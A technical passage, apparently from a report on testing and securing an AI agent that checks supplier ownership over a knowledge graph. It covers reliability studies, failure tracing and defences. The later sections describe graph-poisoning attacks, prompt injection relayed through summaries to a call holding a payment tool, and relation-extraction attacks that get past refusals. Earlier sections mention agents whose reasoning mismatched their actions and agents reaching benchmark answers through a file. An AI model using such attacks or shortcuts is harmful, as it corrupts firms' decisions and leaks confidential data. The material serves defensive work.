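*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on 165 tasks from GAIA, a general test that involves web browsing and files, and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench. Each agent ran every task five times under the same conditions. The researchers also reworded each task in five ways, made tools fail with a probability of 20%, and changed the names and formats of data. After each task, they asked the agent how confident it was.

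The table shows the range across the 15 agents in Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's online results page.

| Measure | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 16.7% | 80.0% |
| Outcome consistency (same result in repeated runs) | 0.55 | 0.87 |
| Accuracy kept when the instructions are reworded | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| Accuracy kept when tools fail | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| Discrimination (more confidence in right answers than in wrong ones) | 0.54 | 0.75 |
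| Overall reliability | 0.69 | 0.87 |

Outcome consistency is the average across tasks of (2p − 1)^2, where p is the share of a task's runs that succeed. A task that succeeds in all five runs or in none scores 1, and one that succeeds in four scores 0.36. The preprint's formula wrongly gave 0 to every task with mixed results, so consistency figures from that version are too low.

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that reliability improved only slightly over 24 months while accuracy rose. The gains were moderate on the airline tasks and barely visible on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, possibly because they have more ways to approach a task.

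This conclusion depends partly on how the study defines reliability. An agent that always fails counts as perfectly consistent. The least accurate agent scored 0.80 for outcome consistency, higher than ten of the others. For a firm, the chance of repeated success matters more. With five runs per task, one can estimate pass^2 from the accuracy A and the outcome consistency C:

pass^2 = A − 5 · (1 − C) / 16

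This gives about 10% for the least accurate agent and 75% for the most accurate one. By this measure, the most accurate agent is also far more dependable, although its score still drops by about five points when it has to succeed twice.

The discrimination scores are more worrying for the buyer. The most accurate agent scored 0.54, and a score of 0.5 means an agent's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones no better than a coin toss. The buyer's firm therefore can't rely on the agent's stated confidence to choose which answers a person should check.

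*Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026), a study of agents that diagnose the causes of system failures, gives stronger evidence of progress. It compared a model called Luna with a stronger one, Sol, running each three times on every case. With Sol, the share of cases solved at least once was only 2 to 7 points higher, but the share solved in some runs and not others fell from 32–36% to 7–8%, so most of the improvement was in consistency. With Luna, one agent's score ranged from 62% to 76% over the three runs, which is enough to reverse a comparison based on a single run.

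Even the newest models' results still vary between runs. In *ChiProgramBench* (2026), agents rebuilt circuits by experimenting on the circuits' pins, with two runs of each of 18 tasks. GPT-6 Astra passed both runs on five tasks, or seven when it had guidance about the circuit's function, and Claude Opus 5.5 passed both on six. Scores on the two runs of a task differed by an average of 7 to 16 percentage points. This is a small test on an unusual task, so it gives little indication of how much results would vary in an ownership check.

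Whether reliability has improved as fast as accuracy therefore depends on the task and the measure. None of these studies tested an agent that follows ownership relations in a graph, so the buyer's firm has to measure its own system.

### A test plan for the buyer's system

A reasonable plan has 200 tasks and about 2,000 runs. The perturbed tests use 100 of those tasks, so the firm can compare each result with the unperturbed one.

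| Test | Tasks | Runs per task | Total runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same question repeated | 200 | 5 | 1,000 |
| Reworded questions | 100 | 5 wordings, once each | 500 |
| Changed order and format of data | 100 | 3 | 300 |
| Lookups that fail 20% of the time | 100 | 2 | 200 |

2,000 runs would cost about $1,630 if each question used 272,000 tokens, as with Chen and colleagues' more compact agent, at the $3 per million tokens assumed earlier. Paying staff to prepare 200 correct answers will probably cost more.

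**Tasks.** Each task should involve a different group of companies where possible, because ten questions about Cedar Group would tend to fail together. The set should include the ownership chains and name clashes already described, as well as stakes that an owner has sold and owners who hold 30% through each of two companies. Two people should work out each answer separately. Of the original 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, 24 had faults, and Princeton's *Benchmark* lists wrong answer keys, unclear instructions and answers that broke the airline's policy.

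The agent must not have access to the answers during a test. Researchers at Princeton found that agents could reach the answers to the GAIA benchmark through a file in their working directory and through copies online.

**Perturbed inputs.** A person should check that each rewording keeps the meaning. For example, "Which suppliers does a sanctioned company control?" and "Which suppliers does a sanctioned company own shares in?" have different answers. To vary the format, the firm can write Cedar's stake as "60%" instead of 0.6, or list Alder Parts Ltd before Alder Parts GmbH. In the runs with failed lookups, the firm should count incomplete checks separately from false reports that a supplier is clear, which are much more harmful.

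A program can score a run by comparing the registration numbers, contracts and holds with the reference answers. It should also check the trace for an approval before each hold. τ-bench checks only the final database and the information in the agent's replies, and a test that did the same here would accept a correct hold that nobody approved.

The trace should include each tool call's arguments as well as the tool's name. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) found that, across 1,140 runs, agents chose similar tools in a similar order (a score of 0.87) but were less consistent in the arguments they supplied (0.69). The buyer's agent might look up an owner in every run but sometimes supply the wrong Alder Parts as the argument.

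Differences between runs can also help identify tasks that need a closer look. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) found that agents were more often right on tasks where they repeated the same actions, partly because those tasks were easier. However, comparing runs can't reveal an error in the graph that every run shares.

**Confidence intervals.** A 95% confidence interval comes from a method that captures the true value in about 95% of repeated tests. The firm should first calculate the success rate for each task, then the mean of those rates and their standard deviation s. With T tasks, the interval is approximately

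mean ± 1.96 · s / √T

Suppose 160 of the 200 tasks succeed in all five runs, 20 succeed in four and 20 succeed in one. The mean success rate is 90%, with an interval from about 87% to 93%. Treating the 1,000 runs as independent would give 88% to 92%, which is too narrow because runs of the same task tend to succeed or fail together. The pass^5 estimate is 160/200, or 80%, and its Wilson interval, a standard interval for proportions, is 74% to 85%.

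The number of tasks matters most for rare and serious mistakes. The margin in the table is for a 90% success rate in the worst case, where each task either always succeeds or always fails. The last column gives the 95% upper limit on the share of tasks that would lead to a wrong hold when the test finds no wrong holds.

| Tasks | Margin for a 90% success rate | Wrong-hold rate still possible after none in the test |
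|---|---|---|
| 50 | ±8.3 points | 5.8% |
| 100 | ±5.9 points | 3.0% |
| 200 | ±4.2 points | 1.5% |
| 400 | ±2.9 points | 0.7% |

Repeating the same 200 tasks more times would improve the estimate of consistency but add little evidence about wrong holds on other suppliers. Finding no wrong holds in 200 tasks is still compatible with a true rate as high as 3 in 200.

The firm should set its pass marks before it sees the results, and repeat the test after any change to the model, the prompts or the graph. To compare two versions, it should run both on the same tasks and calculate the interval from the per-task differences. A rebuilt index needs its own test, because all 2,000 runs on one knowledge graph are exposed to the same mistakes in it.

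## Tracing a wrong result to its cause

When the buyer's system places a hold on the wrong company, the error is easy to find because the payment system records the account number. But the cause may be a months-old mistake in the graph. If a developer corrects only the hold, the mistake in the graph can cause another error in the next run.

### The five-stage failure chain

Bommireddy and Bommireddy arrange the possible faults in a sequence of five stages. Each stage uses the output of earlier ones, and an agent can repeat some stages several times.

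1. Source and graph: a document is false or out of date, or the program distorts it while building the graph.
2. Retrieval: the search starts from the wrong entity, misses an exception or stops too early.
3. Reasoning: the model draws a conclusion that the evidence doesn't support.
4. Coordination and action: a mistaken conclusion becomes a new search, a message to another agent or a tool call.
5. Human and outcome: a person trusts the result or acts on it, and somebody suffers the consequences.

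They also describe three mechanisms that make it hard to infer an error's origin from the final result. Amplification means one fault affects many later results. Relabelling means an early fault looks like a fault of a later stage. Loss of observability means a summary, handover or action omits details needed to find the origin.

The chain is a synthesis of published research, and nobody has tested it in a deployed system. One reviewer screened most of the literature. The chain is useful as a list of places to look for faults, but it doesn't show how often they begin at each stage or how far they usually spread.

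### A payment hold on the wrong supplier

Suppose loose name matching has merged the buyer's two suppliers into one entity, "Alder Parts". This entity is linked to Birch Holding, which owns the GmbH, and to the supplier accounts of both firms. The buyer asks the usual question, and the run ends with a hold on Alder Parts Ltd.

| Stage | What happens | What the trace records | Check that would have stopped it |
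|---|---|---|---|
| Source and graph | The program merges the two suppliers | One entity with two registration numbers | Refuse to merge companies whose registration numbers differ |
| Retrieval | A query finds a path from Cedar Group through Birch to "Alder Parts" | The query, the path and the source of each relation | Reject any path containing a company with two registration numbers |
| Reasoning | The model concludes that Cedar controls "Alder Parts", and a verifier agrees | The verifier's input, which is the path alone | Compare the company named in the ownership source with both supplier accounts |
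| Coordination and action | The program takes the first of two accounts, which belongs to Alder Parts Ltd, and requests a hold | Both accounts and the one in the request | Require the account's registration number to match the one in the ownership source |
| Human and outcome | A person approves a hold on "Alder Parts" | The text on the approval screen and the decision | Show the full company name, registration number and source sentence |

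The verifier is a second model call that receives the same merged entity as the first, so it confirms the first call's result. The register extract gives the full name, Alder Parts GmbH, but the program didn't include the extract in the verifier's input. Even with the extract, a model might treat "Alder Parts" as a short form of the same name.

This run shows all three mechanisms. The merge also adds Alder Parts Ltd's contracts to the answer, and it will affect every later question about either Alder company. The hold looks like a bad choice of account, so a developer might rewrite the step that chooses accounts and never examine the graph. The model writes only "Alder Parts" in its answer, without the registration numbers, so the person who approves the hold cannot tell the two companies apart. Meanwhile, the firm keeps paying Alder Parts GmbH, the supplier that Cedar does control.

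The check on merges takes the least computation of the five because the program runs it only once, while the others run for every question. The account check is still useful because it can also catch a wrong account unrelated to the merge.

### How multi-agent systems fail

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) classifies failures from recorded runs. The researchers first collected more than 150 traces from five systems, most of them for writing software, using tasks the systems were meant to handle. Six experts helped label the traces. They began without fixed categories, described the faults they found, and grouped similar ones until new traces added nothing new. This produced MAST, a taxonomy of 14 kinds of failure in three categories. The shares below come from the April 2025 version, which covers more than 200 tasks.

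| Category | Share of failures | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Specification issues | 41.8% | Disobeying the task's requirements, repeating a finished step |
| Inter-agent misalignment | 36.9% | Failing to ask for clarification, ignoring another agent's input |
| Task verification | 21.3% | Stopping too early, checking too little or checking wrongly |

Another diagram in the same version gives the shares as 37%, 31% and 31%, so small differences between the categories mean little.

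Three annotators first labelled five traces with the draft taxonomy and agreed poorly, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.24 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect). After they split, merged and rewrote the definitions over several rounds, kappa rose to 0.88. Cemri and colleagues used OpenAI's o1 model to label further traces, and its kappa against the experts was 0.77. The NeurIPS version of *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* comes with more than 1,600 annotated traces.

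Cemri and colleagues also tried to repair some of the systems by clarifying the agents' roles and arranging them differently. They report that ChatDev, a group of agents that imitates a software company, improved by 15.6%. ChatDev had solved only a third of its programming tasks before the changes, so it would still have failed more than half. The researchers conclude that simple fixes aren't enough and that many failures come from the way a system is organised. They tested models of the GPT-4o generation, though, and newer ones may respond differently.

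*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) points out that MAST covers only systems whose agents share an orchestrator and a workspace. The buyer's system has a shared state, so this limit matters little here. It matters more that none of MAST's 14 kinds of failure is a fault in the source data. Someone who classified the Alder run with MAST would probably choose "incorrect verification", which is accurate but doesn't lead back to the merge.

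### Whether a model can find the faulty step

Reading traces takes a lot of time. For *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025), three experts spent 84 hours in total labeling 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems. The resulting dataset, Who&When, records the responsible agent and the decisive step of each failure. The decisive step is the earliest one where correcting the error, and continuing correctly from there, would have turned the failure into a success. The experts were unsure about 15% to 30% of their first labels and settled these by discussion.

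Zhang and colleagues then asked GPT-4o to find the same agents and steps. In one method, it read the whole log at once. In another, it read one step at a time and stopped when it detected a mistake. A third method, which repeatedly halved the log, had results between those of the other two.

In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that Who&When made the task too hard because its logs contain the agents' outputs but not their inputs. They estimate that developers couldn't reliably find the cause in at least 21% of Who&When's cases. Their benchmark, TraceElephant, has 220 failures with full traces and programs that a tester can rerun. Their best method without reruns lets an agent search the trace. In another version, the agent also reruns the system to test possible causes.

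| Test | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Who&When, random guess | 20.6% | 11.6% |
| Who&When, whole log at once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| Who&When, one step at a time | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| TraceElephant, no inputs or system details | 54% | 17% |
| TraceElephant, full trace | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| TraceElephant, full trace and reruns | 66.7% | 33.3% |

The Who&When figures are averages across two types of system and across tests with and without the correct answer to the task. The TraceElephant figures are for tests where the correct answer was available. Without it, the version with reruns found the right step 27.6% of the time.

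On Who&When, even the best method was only slightly better than chance at finding the step that caused the failure, and accuracy fell almost to zero on the longest logs, which had 93 to 130 steps. The predictions were more useful in aggregate, because every method correctly identified the agent that caused the most failures in the hand-built system, even though many individual predictions were wrong. Complete traces helped much more than reruns, which is a good reason to record inputs.

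The two benchmarks also assign blame differently. Who&When counts the earliest decisive error as the correct answer. TraceElephant counts the verifier's step instead if the verifier was supposed to catch an earlier mistake and missed it. This is reasonable if the aim is to improve the verifier, but it rewards a method for blaming the verifier rather than the step where the mistake began. A fault in the graph may not be among the possible answers. *ReCast* (2026), for example, considers only the model's actions as candidates, so it could not identify the Alder merge, which happened before the run began.

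Another approach looks for the error using a model's internal values instead of its written verdict. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026), a classifier using the internal values of a small Qwen model found the step that caused the failure in 47.6% of failures from automatically generated systems. Prompting the same model found it in at most 14.3%. These percentages are consistent with a sample of only 63 cases, and the method requires access to the model's weights.

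Trained classifiers can also succeed for the wrong reason. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) examined a benchmark with one error planted in each run. In one of its systems, the agent's written reasoning stopped at the planted error in 310 of 311 runs, so a rule that picked the last step with any reasoning was right 99.7% of the time. Models trained on these labels scored at least as well, but lost 31 to 99 points when Xu and Gao added plausible reasoning after the error.

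### Replaying a run with one result corrected

A replay tests a suspected cause directly. The program returns to an earlier point, replaces one result with a correct one and continues. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) uses this method to score diagnoses without human labels. The tests use a simulated back office where small models handle refunds, product recalls and stock. A second model reads a failed run, picks one step and proposes a replacement action. The original agent then continues from that action five times.

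An agent might also succeed on a second attempt without any help. Canale and Soulis therefore run a control in which the agent repeats its original action and continues another five times:

causal repair = success rate with the replacement − success rate with the original action

In a test of 13 recent models on 62 failures, Grok 4.7 had the highest causal repair score, 51.3 points. GPT-6 Astra came eighth and Claude Fable 5.1 twelfth, but the Claude models ran below their highest reasoning setting, and no difference between any two models was statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. Five of the failures were not repaired by any model. A cause proposed by a current model therefore still needs testing.

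A model that is good at diagnosing failures also isn't necessarily good at preventing them. In a second test, models watched a run and could replace one irreversible action before it happened. GPT-6.1 Sol was among the best at diagnosing failures afterwards but the weakest of five models at preventing them.

For the wrong hold, a developer could proceed as follows.

1. Restore the conditions of the original run. A LangGraph checkpoint contains the program's state but not the knowledge graph or the replies of outside services. The developer therefore needs the graph version from that day, the recorded replies and a test copy of the payment system.
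2. Rerun the program from the checkpoint five times without changes. If some of these runs succeed, chance played a part in the failure, and any proposed repair has to do better than this control.
3. Correct one intermediate result at a time, starting with the hold request and working back towards the graph. A correction to the graph requires a restart from before the first graph query.
4. Look for the stage that received correct inputs and produced a wrong output.

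Suppose all five unchanged runs place the wrong hold. Correcting the account number in the request gives the right hold five times out of five, and so does separating the suppliers in the graph. Both changes have a causal repair of 100 points, so identifying the origin also requires checking what each step received. The step that chose the account had received two firms' accounts under one company, so its input was already wrong. The program that built the graph had received documents with two different registration numbers but created a single entity from them, so it is the origin.

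This procedure requires someone to know the correct result at each stage. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) describes an alternative that reruns a step with the same model and measures how much the outcomes change. Its validation used only synthetic cases. It would also help little with the Alder merge, because the model would probably draw the same conclusion from the same merged entity.

### Testing with known defects

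A team can also plant defects in a test copy of the system and record where each one is detected. Bommireddy and Bommireddy propose four measures for such a test.

- Origin detection is whether the system recognises the defect at the stage where it began. Over a set of defects, it becomes a percentage.
- Propagation depth is the number of boundaries between stages that the defect crosses before detection.
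- Containment is the share of triggered defects that the system stops before they cross its authorised outcome boundary. For the buyer, a defect crosses it when it causes a wrong hold or a wrong final answer.
- Recovery completeness is the share of affected records, such as graph entries, logs and answers, that the team can identify and correct.

The table shows invented results for ten defects, all of which affected a run. The stages have the same numbers as in the failure chain.

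| Defect | Starts at stage | Detected at stage | Depth | Contained | Records corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two suppliers merged | 1 | 5, after a complaint | 4 | No | 6 of 9 |
| Cedar's stake stored as 6% | 1 | 3 | 2 | Yes | 3 of 3 |
| Birch's owner missing | 1 | Never | Unknown | No | 0 of 4 |
| Expired ownership marked as current | 1 | 1 | 0 | Yes | 1 of 1 |
| Search starts from the wrong supplier | 2 | 2 | 0 | Yes | 1 of 1 |
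| Relation reversed in a query | 2 | 2 | 0 | Yes | 1 of 1 |
| Renewal date misread | 3 | 3 | 0 | Yes | 1 of 1 |
| A 25% stake treated as control | 3 | 4 | 1 | Yes | 2 of 2 |
| Wrong account in a hold request | 4 | 5, by the approver | 1 | Yes | 2 of 2 |
| Hold request sent twice | 4 | 4 | 0 | Yes | 1 of 1 |

Five of the ten defects were detected at the stage where they originated, so origin detection is 50%. The nine detected defects crossed eight boundaries in total, for a mean depth of 0.9. The system contained eight of the ten defects (80%), and the team corrected 18 of the 25 affected records (72%).

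The mean depth leaves out the missing owner, which nobody detected, and so makes the system look better than it is. A report should give the number of undetected defects beside the mean. The totals also hide a weakness in the graph, where only one of four defects was detected at its own stage, compared with four of the other six. Both uncontained defects began in the graph, so the buyer's firm should improve its checks on merges and missing owners first. Ten defects are enough to find such weak points but not to estimate a rate, since the 95% Wilson interval for containment runs from 49% to 94%.

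Planted defects should resemble real ones. In a second benchmark that Xu and Gao examined, a simple classifier that read only the words of the current turn found 65.7% of planted errors but 20.0% of natural ones. GPT-4.1 found 48.1% of the planted errors and 54.5% of the natural ones. The planted and natural errors came from different mixes of tasks, which may explain part of the gap. The buyer's firm can make its planted defects more realistic by copying mistakes it has found in its own graph, and by changing the data rather than instructing the model to make an error.

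### What a trace should contain

Replays and defect tests are only possible if the trace contains enough detail. The minimum set of fields below combines those recorded in TraceElephant with those that Bommireddy and Bommireddy recommend, adapted to the buyer's system.

| Part of the run | What to record |
|---|---|
| Setup | The question, the date, and the versions of the program, model, prompts and graph |
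| Retrieval | Each query with its values, the possible starting entities, the results, the filters and the reason for stopping |
| Model calls | The complete input, the output and the settings |
| Checks | The evidence the verifier received, its verdict, and the source for or against each claim |
| Actions | Each tool call with its arguments and reply, including failed and refused calls |
| Approval | The text the person saw, who decided, and the decision |
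| Correction | The records the error affected and what somebody did about each one |

The complete input is the most useful part of the trace for explaining the wrong hold. If the log contains only "verifier: approved", a reader can't tell that the verifier received no source sentence. Complete inputs can contain confidential contract terms, so the trace also needs access labels.

A trace can include the model's stated reasoning, but nothing guarantees that this reasoning matches the process that led to the action. In the MAST traces, about 14% of the failures were mismatches between an agent's reasoning and what it then did. Even when the model reports its reasoning accurately, that reasoning can rest on false evidence. In the Alder run, the model might write that Cedar owns 60% of Birch and Birch owns all of Alder Parts, which follows from the graph but doesn't reveal the merge.

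Stated reasoning is still a useful clue to the cause. When Xu and Gao removed it from the traces with planted errors, three models' accuracy at finding the faulty step fell by 42 to 46 points. If a model writes that it chose an account because the invoice number matched, a developer can test that reason by replaying the step with a different invoice number and checking whether the model still chooses that account.

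## Protecting the system from hostile content

The merge of the two Alder companies was an accident, but an attacker could cause the same kind of error on purpose. The firm receives documents from suppliers, and a program that collects news or web pages can pick up text from anyone. The writer of any such text can include a false fact or an instruction to the model. Other attackers may want to copy the graph's contents or exploit faults in the software that runs the system.

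### False facts in a graph

Poisoning means adding or changing documents so that a system gives wrong answers. *GraphRAG under Fire* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) first tested PoisonedRAG, an attack designed for vector RAG. For each target question, PoisonedRAG adds a few short passages that are worded like the question and contain a wrong answer. The table shows how often the attack succeeded. The graph systems used GPT-4o-mini, which is now an old model.

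| Questions | Vector RAG | Microsoft GraphRAG | LightRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MuSiQue) | 88.4% | 57.6% | 59.6% |
| Geography | 71.6% | 59.3% | 61.9% |
| Medicine | 69.5% | 58.9% | 56.8% |
| Cybersecurity | 97.4% | 68.4% | 63.2% |

Building a graph weakens the attack in several ways. The model that extracts relations may leave out part of a false passage. When a chunk contains both a true and a false statement, the model tends to record the true one. Retrieval then favours relations between well-connected entities, and an entity that appears only in the false passages has few connections.

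Liang and colleagues also designed an attack on graphs, GRAGPoison, which targets relations that several questions share. For example, questions about how to detect the malware Stuxnet and how to stop it both depend on which technique Stuxnet uses, so one false relation about the technique can make both answers wrong. In the buyer's graph, a false owner for Birch Holding would affect every question about any supplier that Birch owns. GRAGPoison adds more false relations to support the first and presents the false fact as a recent change. The attacker doesn't need access to the graph, because they can use a model to guess the relevant relations from the questions.

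GRAGPoison succeeded on 75.8% to 96.4% of the questions when GPT-4o wrote the false text, and on up to 98% when the attacker knew the relations behind each question. Each false relation affected 2.3 to 3.4 questions on average. These rates count any wrong answer, so they can include questions that the system would have got wrong anyway. But a version that aimed for one particular wrong answer still succeeded 73.8% to 95.0% of the time, so ordinary mistakes can't explain much of the result. Answers to other questions stayed the same, so a general accuracy test would not reveal the attack.

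### Later tests of graph poisoning

In *KEPo*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) describe an attack that starts from a true fact and invents a history in which that fact gradually changes into the false claim the attacker wants to plant. The link to true facts helps the false text join an existing community in the graph. They compared the attack with GRAGPoison on three sets of questions.

| System | GRAGPoison | KEPo |
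|---|---|---|
| Microsoft GraphRAG, global search | 10.7% | 31.7% |
| Microsoft GraphRAG, local search | 53.8% | 72.2% |
| LightRAG, local search | 49.1% | 65.3% |
| HippoRAG 2 | 46.9% | 61.7% |
| Vector RAG | 79.5% | 79.8% |

GRAGPoison's lower rates here come partly from the choice of questions. On questions from MuSiQue, which both papers used, it succeeded 80.2% of the time with local search, not far below the 89.2% that Liang and colleagues reported. Global search was harder to mislead because a small amount of false text rarely dominates a whole community. Both attacks succeeded most often against vector RAG, so switching to it from GraphRAG would not alone make a firm safer.

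An attacker who can edit existing documents needs to change very little to cause wrong answers. In *A Few Words Can Distort Graphs* (2025), changes to less than 0.05% of the text cut answer accuracy from 95% to 50%. A second attack, aimed at specific answers, succeeded more than 93% of the time.

Attacks succeeded much less often in a test on building regulations. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases* (He, 2026), a master's thesis, tested a system that combined LightRAG with a DeepSeek V4 model on 150 questions about British rules, such as the minimum width of an escape stair. Adding five false passages per question succeeded on 33 questions, and an attack on shared relations succeeded on 22. This order was the reverse of the prediction registered before the first attack, but the difference was not statistically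 significant after correction for multiple tests.

He's strict definition of success required the answer to contain the attacker's value and omit the right one. Under the attack with false passages, the right value disappeared from about 60% of answers, including many that did not contain the attacker's value. The definition also missed some serious errors. In a separate test with three invented amendments to the rules, all 18 answers repeated the false value and claimed that it had replaced the old one, but many counted as correct because they also mentioned the old value.

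Liang and colleagues' attack, GRAGPoison, also relied on presenting the false fact as more recent than the true one. Removing this technique lowered the attack's success rate by an average of 18.3 percentage points, the largest drop among the five techniques tested for wording and placing a false relation. The technique is a problem for an ownership check because companies do change hands, so the system can't simply ignore new documents.

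### Checking where a document came from

Most defences that examine only the wording of a text or question have done badly. Liang and colleagues lowered GRAGPoison's success rate by at most 2.9 points by rephrasing the user's questions, and by at most 5.8 points by letting the model draw on its own knowledge. They also tried to detect false text by how predictable its wording was. For text written by Llama 3.1, finding 80% of the false passages meant flagging 60% of the genuine ones. In a collection with 10 false passages and 10,000 genuine ones, a reviewer would have to read about 6,000 genuine passages to find eight false ones. For text written by GPT-4o, the method was hardly better than guessing.

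Labels showing how trustworthy each source was worked better, reducing the attack success rate on MuSiQue from 89.2% to 45.7%. However, the researchers already knew which passages were false and gave them the lower score. A real firm would not have that knowledge.

He tested a stricter source check, which removes any retrieved passage that does not come from a registered document. The program identifies registered documents by a hash, a short code calculated from a file's contents. Editing the file changes its hash. The table compares this check with two others, all tested against the attack on shared relations.

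| Defence | Attack succeeded | System refused to answer | Right answers to attacked questions | Right answers to other questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.7% | 0% | 42.1% | 89.7% |
| Source check | 2.3% | 0% | 85.6% | 92.3% |
| Comparing relations with a table of known values | 16.7% | 0% | 44.9% | 87.2% |
| Comparing the answer with its cited evidence | 4.6% | 72.2% | 4.6% | 15.4% |

The last defence has a low attack success rate mainly because the system refused to answer most of the attacked questions. With all three defences together, no attack succeeded, but only 16.7% of answers to attacked questions were right. A supplier could truthfully advertise an attack success rate of zero for a system that answers few questions, so a buyer should also ask for the refusal rate.

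The source check did not measurably reduce accuracy here, but it lowered accuracy on ordinary questions by 32 points when He combined it with another way of searching the graph. The check verifies only where a document came from, so a false statement in a registered document would pass.

The source check also missed some unregistered content. He added a genuine amendment to the index without registering it, and the system still answered 17 of 20 questions that depended on it, compared with three when the amendment was not in the index. The check had removed the amendment's passages, but the amendment's wording was already in the descriptions of entities and relations, and those descriptions do not record their sources. Wording from a false document could get through the same way. The buyer's firm should therefore check documents before indexing them and store a source with every description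 as well as every relation.

This takes staff time and delays the use of new documents. It would also reject useful material from unknown sources, such as a news report that correctly names a hidden owner. The firm could keep such reports in a separate collection and use them only to decide which companies to investigate.

### Instructions hidden in text

A poisoning attack adds false claims to the data. Prompt injection instead uses text that the model treats as an instruction, for example to skip a check or call a tool. The instruction can be in a retrieved document, a tool's output or stored memory. An instruction in memory is especially persistent because it can affect every later run that reads the memory.

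In 2024, InjecAgent and AgentDojo tested agents that read hostile text while using tools, and AgentPoison planted text in an agent's memory or knowledge base. Bommireddy and Bommireddy cite all three as evidence that the danger is real. The tests predate current models, so their attack success rates are mainly of historical interest.

A graph can filter out some injected instructions. Chen and colleagues explain that the extraction model looks for entities and relations, and a command to ignore earlier instructions usually contains neither, so it tends not to enter the graph. This protection is incomplete because LightRAG, HippoRAG 2 and Microsoft's local search also give original passages to the model that writes the answer. An attacker could also target the extraction model itself, which has to read the whole text.

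Splitting a task can carry an instruction from a harmless step to a dangerous one. Suppose one model call reads annual reports and another can place payment holds:

1. The first call opens a report that contains an instruction to put Alder Parts Ltd on hold. This call has no payment tool, so it can't obey.
2. It includes the instruction in its summary, and the program saves the summary in the state.
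3. The second call reads the summary. The instruction now appears to come from the firm's own program, and this call has the tool to carry it out.

The main protection is to keep the payment tool away from any model call that reads outside text, directly or through another call's summary. In the buyer's system, ordinary code places the hold only after a person approves it. An injected instruction could still lead the model to propose a wrong hold or omit an owner, but it couldn't make the model pay, block or release anything by itself. This makes the system less flexible, because a developer has to program every permitted action in advance. The person who approves a hold can also make a mistake, particularly if the request repeats the attacker's explanation.

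Separating instructions from data adds some protection. The ownership call returns registration numbers, shares, dates and source numbers in fixed fields, which leaves little room for a command. Company names and quoted sentences can still contain one, so the program should not pass them to a later call unless that call needs them. Fixed fields also lose information, such as a lawyer's remark that a trust may control a company. A hostile instruction could also make the model report a share of 0.06 instead of 0.6, and the record would still be valid.

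Bommireddy and Bommireddy propose a contract for each point where evidence or authority passes from one part of a system to another:

C = (I, P, O, V, F)

Each stage's contract specifies the accepted input (I), the policy that applies (P), the record the stage produces (O), the check before release (V) and the response if the check fails (F). For a payment hold, the input could be a registration number, an account and the sources. The policy would allow a hold only after a positive control check, and the program would verify that the account belongs to the company with that registration number. If it didn't, the program would stop and record the reason. The contracts don't allow retrieved text or messages from other agents to grant new permissions. Neither the contracts nor the Bommireddys' failure chain has been tested in a deployed system.

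Prompts and filters are weaker protection. Chen and colleagues told the model to ignore instructions in retrieved text, and separately scanned the text for suspicious commands. Neither lowered KEPo's success by more than 0.6 points. KEPo adds false facts rather than commands, so the result is unsurprising and is little evidence of how well these defences work against prompt injection. In work by Giri and colleagues (2026), a checking agent reportedly blocked injected instructions reliably but had difficulty detecting changed facts, such as one company's name swapped for another's. A firm therefore needs separate defences against false facts and hidden instructions.

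### What users can learn from a graph

A graph can also reveal information to people who have no right to see it. For example, a community summary that draws on a confidential contract could reveal the price to a buyer who is not allowed to read the contract.

The safest remedy is to filter documents by access rights before the model writes the summary. Removing confidential sentences afterwards is harder, because the model may have combined them with public information. Filtering first can take much more computation, because each combination of access rights may need its own summaries. If the firm grants access to four confidential folders independently, there are 2^4, or 16, possible combinations. Giving every summary the strictest access label among its sources takes less computation, but many users could not read summaries that are mostly public. The buyer's system avoids this problem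 because it has no community summaries, though its entity descriptions need the same care.

Relations can leak even without a summary. *Exposing Privacy Risks in Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Liu, Zhang and Wang, 2025) tested graphs built from company emails and medical conversations, using 250 queries per test to try to extract their contents. The graph systems revealed less of the original text than vector RAG but more entities and relations, and more data leaked as the number of queries grew. Summarising the retrieved material reduced leakage when the attacker was collecting anything available, but could increase it when the attacker targeted a particular person or company, because the summary kept the important details.

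Song, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Graphs Don't Stay Secret*, tested whether an authorised user could reconstruct all the direct relations of one chosen entity. The system's prompt forbade the model to reveal the structure of the graph. Earlier attacks that openly asked for the retrieved records met with refusals almost every time. Song and colleagues instead presented the request as ordinary work on the records and spread it over a few dozen queries. They measured the result with the F1 score, which combines the precision P and recall R of the reported relations:

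F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The attack reached an F1 of up to 82.9 out of 100, counting a relation as correct only if its type was also correct. Monitoring for suspicious queries reduced the leakage but did not stop it. The researchers' own defences, which disrupt the link between each retrieved record and its details, did little harm to the quality of ordinary answers. With several defences in place, the attack still reached an F1 of 14.8 against one model.

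Both studies treat the whole graph as confidential, so they don't show how often a system reveals restricted facts to users who may read part of it. For those users, the database should remove forbidden relations before the model receives anything, so that the model cannot reveal them. Some answers will then be incomplete, and the way the system reports the gaps can still leak information. If it reports one ownership chain as unconfirmed and another as having no owner on file, the buyer can infer that a restricted document names an owner for the first company. The firm can use the same message in both cases, but the buyer then won't know when to ask a colleague with wider access. For a sanctions check, the more informative message is probably worth the small leak.

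### Flaws in LangGraph itself

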